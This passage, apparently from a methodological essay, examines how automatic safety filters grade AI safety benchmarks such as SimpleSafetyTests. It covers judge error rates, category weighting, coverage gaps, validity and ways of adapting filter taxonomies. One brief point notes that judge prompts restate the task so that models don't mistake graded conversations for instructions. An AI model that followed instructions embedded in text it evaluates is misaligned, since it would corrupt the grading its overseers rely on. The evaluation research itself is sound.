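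Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A newer method called PPI++ did better, correctly putting Gemma ahead, though its estimated lead of about 15 points was too large. PPI++ starts from human labels on a sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts that result by comparing the judge's verdicts on the sample with its verdicts on the full test. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less accurate, so a very poor judge does little harm.

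Using PPI++ for a safety benchmark would require labelling a sample of every new model's responses by hand. The filter would then save less work, but the extra labelling seems worthwhile when the filter has known gaps.

A judge's error rates also depend on how it is set up. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one model judge responses to HarmBench using 12 differently worded versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Several models in the middle of the ranking changed places, while the safest and the least safe kept theirs. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was best. Anyone who rewrites a judge's instructions should measure its error rates again.

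### How prompt counts weight the total

A suite's overall unsafe rate is a weighted average:

total unsafe rate = sum over all areas of (area's share of prompts × area's unsafe rate)

SimpleSafetyTests gives each of its five harm areas a weight of 20%. This weighting can determine which model ranks as safer, even when people label all the responses. Zephyr-β gave unsafe responses to 36% of the prompts and Flan-T5 to 37%. On the scam prompts alone, the rates were 55% for Zephyr-β and 20% for Flan-T5. If scams made up 30% of the prompts and the other four areas shared the rest equally, Zephyr-β's overall rate would rise to 38% and Flan-T5's would fall to 35%.

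Prompt counts are often uneven because prompts are easier to collect for some topics than for others. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built their questions from Wikipedia, which evidently has a lot of material on explosives. Of the 987 questions in their full set, 304 are about explosives and only 63 are about fraud. They therefore based their results on a balanced set with at most 20 questions per type of harm.

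The choice of set would change how the filters compare. ShieldGemma flags 17% of the balanced set and WildGuard flags 20%. If each filter flagged the same share of each harm type in the full set as in the balanced set, both would flag about 21% overall. ShieldGemma's share would rise more because about 44% of the extra questions are about explosives, which it flags often.

A category's weight also determines how far an unreliable result in that category can move the total. In Zhang's experiment, the harmful rate for copyright varied by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, while the rate for harassment stayed at zero. Copyright accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 400 prompts, so that variation alone could move the total by about ten percentage points.

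A coverage gap in the filter effectively reduces a harm category's weight in the benchmark's score. Scams make up a fifth of SimpleSafetyTests, with 20 prompts, but if the filter catches 4% of the unsafe responses to them, a model that fails all 20 adds less than one correct flag to the total on average.

### What a zero shows

Vidgen and colleagues say that a 0% rate of unsafe responses on their test suite shows only that testers found no safety risks. The strength of this evidence depends on who graded the responses and which harms the prompts covered.

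When people label all 100 responses and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe responses to similar blunt prompts is probably below about 3%, if the prompts are a fair sample of such requests. This is decent evidence about the five areas taken together, but not about hate speech, privacy or cyber misuse, which the suite doesn't cover. A model that writes racist abuse, tracks down a stranger's address and produces working malware on request could still score zero.

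A count of zero unsafe responses is weak evidence of safety if the filter that produced it rarely detects that kind of harm. Suppose a model helps with all 20 scam prompts, and the filter has an independent 4% chance of catching each unsafe response. The chance that it catches none, giving the model a perfect score, is 0.96^20, or about 44%.

No correction can repair the effect of a coverage gap on a score. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in the agents' conversations. In one test the judge flagged nothing, so the Rogan–Gladen formula had no detections to adjust. The study concludes that a near-zero rate reported by such a judge gives no information about the true rate.

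### Validity

Researchers who study measurement use the term "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or safety. A test has to measure a construct indirectly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark's score provides evidence for claims about the construct it is meant to measure. The same score can therefore be valid evidence for one claim but not for another.

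A test has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. SimpleSafetyTests clearly lacks content validity as a measure of safety in general, because it leaves out whole kinds of harm. It does better as a measure of whether models refuse blunt requests in five areas, though 20 prompts per area is a small number.

A benchmark can also include prompts that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. A helpful answer to that question breaks no sensible policy, so counting it as a failure makes a model look less safe than it is. SimpleSafetyTests largely avoids this problem because its prompts are blunt.

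A gap in the filter damages validity at a later stage, when responses are judged. The suite includes prompts on scams, and the models answer them, but the verdicts give almost no information about fraud. Someone who checked only the list of harm areas would think the test covered fraud. Chouldechova and colleagues separate these two stages by distinguishing the standard that defines an unsafe response from the judge used in its place, and they point out that conclusions about safety concern the standard.

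*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two further checks that compare a test with other measurements. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct give related results, and discriminant validity means that this relation is specific to that construct. A safety score could fail the discriminant validity check if it mostly reflected how capable a model is.

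When Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the models random, harmless articles, such as pages on gardening, the models gave their safest responses, but more of the refusals said only that the articles lacked the information. A model that can't find the answer to a dangerous question gets the same score as one that declines to give it, although the first might well answer once it has the right document.

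Few benchmarks come with enough information to judge how a coverage gap affects their scores. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about half came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, almost half used a contested definition, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example.

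Some of the remedies take little work. Bean and colleagues advise developers to state which aspects of the subject a benchmark leaves out and to measure its parts separately. Fiedler asks developers to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals, and to note whether the scores are raw or corrected. For a safety suite, it would be most useful to report sensitivity and specificity for each harm area, because an average across areas can hide a sensitivity of 4% in one of them.

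### In defence of a narrow suite

A small suite can still be useful. Vidgen and colleagues offer theirs as a first point of testing, which doesn't require covering every harm. Dolly v2's unsafe rate of 69% was enough to show that it was unfit for public use without further safeguards, even without results on hate speech or privacy.

Bad results therefore support broader conclusions than good ones. Vidgen and colleagues argue that a model which fails on simple, blunt prompts is likely to fail on subtler ones. That is plausible, but a model that passes may still fail on subtler prompts, since it may have learned to refuse only obvious requests. Their suite is also small enough for people to label every response, which avoids the filter's gaps. A suite of 12,000 prompts covers more but depends on an automatic grader, which may miss some of the failures the extra prompts reveal.

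The defence holds only if the claim is as narrow as the test. "No unsafe responses to 100 blunt prompts in five areas, as labelled by three people" is a useful statement. "Safe" is a much larger claim, and readers tend to remember it from a table of scores. If a filter grades the responses, the claim must also be limited to the areas where someone has checked that the filter works. With OpenAI's old filter, those areas would have been only child abuse and suicide, and its many false alarms would have made even those rates hard to use.

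## Changing a filter's categories to fit a suite

A team can sometimes close a coverage gap. The quickest way is to add the missing category to the filter's instructions. If that fails, the team can switch to a filter built to apply any written policy, or train a filter on examples of the missing harm. It can also look for a suite and a filter that use the same list of categories.

### New categories in the prompt

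Inan and colleagues replaced the category list in Llama Guard's prompt and tested the result on OpenAI's moderation set of 1,680 labelled prompts, using area under the precision-recall curve as the score.

| What Llama Guard's prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own categories | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories, with short descriptions | 0.847 |
| The same, with two to four examples per category | 0.872 |

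OpenAI's own filter, which uses the same categories as the test set, scored 0.856. Most of Llama Guard's gain came from the examples. Some of these were safe texts that look unsafe, which help the model learn what a category excludes.

The gains were small, partly because Llama Guard's own list already covered most of OpenAI's categories at the time. The test doesn't show whether a prompt can add a category of harm that was rare in the filter's training data. It also used only users' prompts, but grading a suite means judging responses.

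The same method can be applied to newer versions. *OwlSight* (2026), a paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, adds its own criteria to Llama Guard 4 as a custom category in the official template. It does not change Qwen3Guard's categories, because that filter's taxonomy is fixed. *AdaGuard* (2026) puts a new policy in Qwen3Guard's prompt, but the filter still uses its own categories. A user who pastes in five harm areas could therefore get verdicts that look customised but are still based on the filter's original categories. A quick check is to add a rule against something harmless, such as mentioning bicycles, and see whether the verdicts change.

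### Filters that read any policy

gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in list of categories, so the suite's harm areas can be used as its policy. The hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) supplies several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right on all of them. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. The general model behind the larger version scored 32.5%, so the extra training helped, but both versions still got at least one policy wrong on more than half of the texts.

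OpenAI also reports F1 scores on public test sets, using the standard formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Both versions had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation set and about 79% to 80% on ToxicChat. Both datasets are weak tests of an unfamiliar taxonomy, because OpenAI used its own policies for the moderation set and adapted some of them for ToxicChat.

Chua and colleagues gave the smaller version their own six Singaporean categories as its taxonomy. Its average F1 over four languages was 82%, the same as Qwen3Guard's with its own fixed list. However, about 77% of the texts in RabakBench are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 87%. F1 doesn't count the safe texts that a filter correctly passes, so on a set like this it is a poor measure of whether a filter can tell safe texts from unsafe ones.

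*SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter for text and images, made by the Chinese company Ant Group, that reads its rules from the prompt. The paper tests how the filter handles changes to those rules. Each example has a usual verdict and a correct verdict under the rules in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for SingGuard in its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one in writing, and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

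| Usual verdict | Verdict under the new rules | SingGuard | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 76% | 52% |
| Safe | Safe | 92% | 94% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 72% | 74% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 57% | 38% |

The last row is the closest to filling a coverage gap, because a new rule forbids something that the usual rules allow. SingGuard caught 57% of these examples. It caught 76% in the first row, where only a new rule applies but the content was already unsafe by the usual standard. SingGuard therefore seems to judge partly by what it learned in training. Most training data already treats fraud as harmful, so a filter given a new rule about scams would probably catch more than 57% of violations.

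Like Llama Guard's, SingGuard's verdict depends on the active policy, so "uncovered risks may still be labeled safe". Whoever writes the policy needs to include a residual category for harms the other categories don't cover.

Models also often misapply long and complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies of about 21 rules each and asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, got the whole set right in 54.0% of cases. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9% when the same rules were rewritten in invented terms.

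These figures overstate the problem for grading. A model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 21 right in only about 53% of cases. But a grader usually needs only one verdict, and a policy for SimpleSafetyTests can have just five or six rules. The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is still a good reason to write rules with as few exceptions as possible.

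### Roblox Guard and its own policy

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, which the gaming company Roblox trained on about 384,000 examples. The company kept each source's own categories instead of merging them, so that the model would learn to work with different category lists.

On the 100 prompts from SimpleSafetyTests, Roblox Guard had an F1 of 100% and Llama Guard 3 had 97%, which means Llama Guard 3 flagged about 94 of them. All the prompts are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would also score 100%.

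Roblox Guard's results look much more impressive on Roblox's own test set, which covers 23 categories, including some that few other lists have, such as directing users to other platforms. Roblox Guard scored 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. Although nearly 174,000 of Roblox Guard's training examples came from language models working from Roblox's policy, Nandwana and colleagues say it achieved this score "without requiring any task-specific tuning". When they trained a version without those examples, the score fell to 20.3%.

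Roblox Guard's high score therefore comes mostly from training on the policy it was tested against. It scored 70.3% on OpenAI's moderation set, which it had not trained on, while Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4%. The Roblox test has only 5 examples of cheating and scams, 14 of child exploitation and 23 of suicide and self-harm, too few for a SimpleSafetyTests grader to learn much about the filter's performance in those areas.

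### Relabelling and retraining

The Roblox experiment suggests that training a filter on a taxonomy can improve it far more than describing the taxonomy in a prompt. The hard part is getting enough labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A filter already trained to detect unsafe content may need fewer labels. When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard further on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

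Existing datasets can supply examples if someone relabels them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* introduces GuardZoo, which combines 32,460 items from nine datasets under 15 categories. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each labelled every item. The researchers accepted a label if all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which happened for 20,133 items, or 62%. Human annotators settled the other 12,327. If all three models made the same mistake, it would probably have gone unnoticed.

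The researchers then trained several filters on seven of the sources and kept ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set for a separate test. These are the results for Llama Guard 3 8B:

| Measure | Before training | After training | After training, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safe or unsafe | 70.0% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| F1 on safe or unsafe | 69.9% | 90.5% | 66.1% |
| Category F1, averaged | 3.9% | 68.8% | 28.9% |
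| Category F1, pooled | 13.8% | 70.4% | 46.4% |

The averaged score, or macro F1, is the mean of 15 F1 scores, one per category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The pooled score, or micro F1, is a single F1 score calculated from the combined hits and mistakes of all categories. Suppose a filter receives 90 unsafe responses about scams and 10 about child abuse, and labels all 100 as scams. Its F1 is 95% for scams and zero for child abuse, so its averaged score across the two categories is 47%. Its pooled score is 90%, and it correctly identified all 100 responses as unsafe.

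Llama Guard's averaged category F1 of 3.9% therefore means that its category labels rarely matched GuardZoo's, not that it missed 96% of the harm. The researchers don't explain how they matched the untrained filters' categories to their own, and a correct flag for "nonviolent crimes" may have received no credit if the expected label was "non-violent unethical behavior". ShieldGemma 2B had an averaged category F1 of 39.9%, although its accuracy of 68.1% was similar to Llama Guard's. For a team that needs only a safe or unsafe verdict, the rise in accuracy from 70% to 88% is the more useful result.

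Much of the improvement disappeared on the held-out sources. The drop in the averaged score may exaggerate the loss, because these sources, two collections of chat and moderation prompts, probably contain few examples of some categories, such as misbehaving AI agents. But the pooled score also fell by 24 points. Accuracy held up better, probably because most of the held-out texts are safe and a filter that flags little will get those right. Qwen3Guard 8B did worse than Llama Guard, with an F1 of 36.9% at classifying texts as safe or unsafe. A retrained filter's results on familiar data will probably overstate how well it grades a new model's responses.

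Adding categories later can also make a filter worse at naming the old ones. This happened when the researchers trained Qwen3Guard on one group of harms after another. Their alternative, RouteGuard, has a separate small filter for each group and a router that selects which filters check a text, so adding a new harm requires one new filter and an updated router. On the held-out sources, though, RouteGuard's best averaged category F1 was only 31%.

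GuardZoo would not be enough for SimpleSafetyTests. None of its 15 categories is named for fraud, and only 70 of its items have child abuse as their sole label. The team would need to collect more examples of both. It shouldn't use the suite's own prompts, because the filter could then learn to recognise those 100 prompts and look better than it is.

### One list for suites and filters

Most of this work would be unnecessary if suites and filters used the same list of categories. Results from different laboratories would also be easier to compare, and a buyer could see from the category names what a filter covers. The MLCommons hazards are the obvious candidate, and a filter that reads its policy from the prompt can apply them without retraining. *CourtGuard* (2026), for example, puts detailed MLCommons policies into gpt-oss-safeguard's prompt.

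Filters that share a list of categories can still perform differently. Chua and colleagues used the same crosswalk for Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. On the Tamil texts, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 47% and Llama Guard 4 an F1 of 74%.

A more serious objection is that everyone would have the same blind spots. Four filters in the RabakBench crosswalk (the two Llama Guards, PolyGuard and DuoGuard) have lists close to the MLCommons one. None has a category matching misconduct that is legal but widely condemned, such as spreading rumours, or mild sexual content unsuitable for children. Judging by their category lists, adding a second or third of these filters would not fill either gap. The gaps are visible only because RabakBench has a different list. If a suite leaves out the same harm as a filter, it has no prompts that could reveal the filter's failures.

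Platforms also have different needs. Roblox has rules about paid random items and soliciting donations, which matter on a children's gaming platform but hardly anywhere else. It considers talk of dating acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for users under 18. Including every such rule in a global list would make it too long to test properly, but leaving them out would make it incomplete for some platforms.

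The best compromise is probably a shared core of harm categories with local additions, scored separately. The core would cover harms that nearly everyone prohibits, including fraud, and would let researchers compare models. Some researchers should still write suites from scratch, because an independent list is one of the few ways to find what the shared core lacks.

### A choice for SimpleSafetyTests

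A team that wants to grade one model's responses in the five areas of SimpleSafetyTests should have people label them instead of using a filter. Three people can label 100 responses in 300 judgements, which is less work than checking a filter properly.

With 30 versions of a model there are 3,000 responses, 600 in each area, and a filter becomes worthwhile. A reasonable first choice is gpt-oss-safeguard with a policy written for the suite. The team can download it and run it on its own computers, so responses about child abuse don't have to go to an outside service, and the filter won't change or shut down between tests. It is slow, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts a similar model reviews. The team should instead send all 3,000 responses to gpt-oss-safeguard, because a fast classifier with no category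 for fraud would bring back the gap in coverage.

The policy needs a definition of each area and a few borderline examples. For scams, it should cover both finished phishing emails and advice on writing them. A sixth rule should cover serious harm outside the five areas. The team should also try a good general model on the same policy, because GPT-4 did so well with a plain question in the 2024 experiment. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares both kinds of model under one 14-category policy. For the general models, it states the task before the policy and again beside the conversation, so that they don't mistake the conversation for instructions.

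The next step is to measure the filter in each area against human labels. Current models may give too few unsafe responses for this, but Vidgen and colleagues share their labelled responses on request, and these include more than 100 unsafe ones per area. The team could use some to improve the policy and set aside 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses per area for the final check. It must choose them without looking at the filter's verdicts, or the sensitivity will come out too high. The results might look like this invented example:

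| Harm area | Unsafe responses caught, of 50 | Safe responses flagged, of 50 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 46 | 2 | Use the filter |
| Physical harm | 47 | 1 | Use the filter |
| Illegal items | 45 | 3 | Use the filter |
| Scams and fraud | 31 | 1 | Label by hand |
| Child abuse | 48 | 2 | Use the filter |

Even 50 unsafe responses give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the filter catches 45 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The team could rewrite the scam rule and test it again, but would need new labelled responses.

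These labelled responses come from 2023 models, and a filter's error rates can change from one model to another, so people should also label a random sample of the new responses, perhaps 40 per area. If few of those are unsafe, the sample will mainly show how often the filter flags safe responses.

In the four areas where the team uses the filter, people can read every response it flags. If 2% of the new responses are unsafe and the error rates stay the same, the filter will flag about 140 of the 2,400 responses in those areas. Roughly two thirds of the flags will be false alarms, and the filter will miss about three unsafe responses. Including the 600 scam responses and the random sample, people would read fewer than 1,000 of the 3,000 responses.

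The team should decide beforehand how to turn the filter's answers into labels, and keep the original answers. *OwlSight* recommends keeping the answers separate from the labels so that researchers can correct a scoring decision without running the filter again. The team should publish the score with the policy text and the sensitivity for each area, and state that people graded the scam responses.
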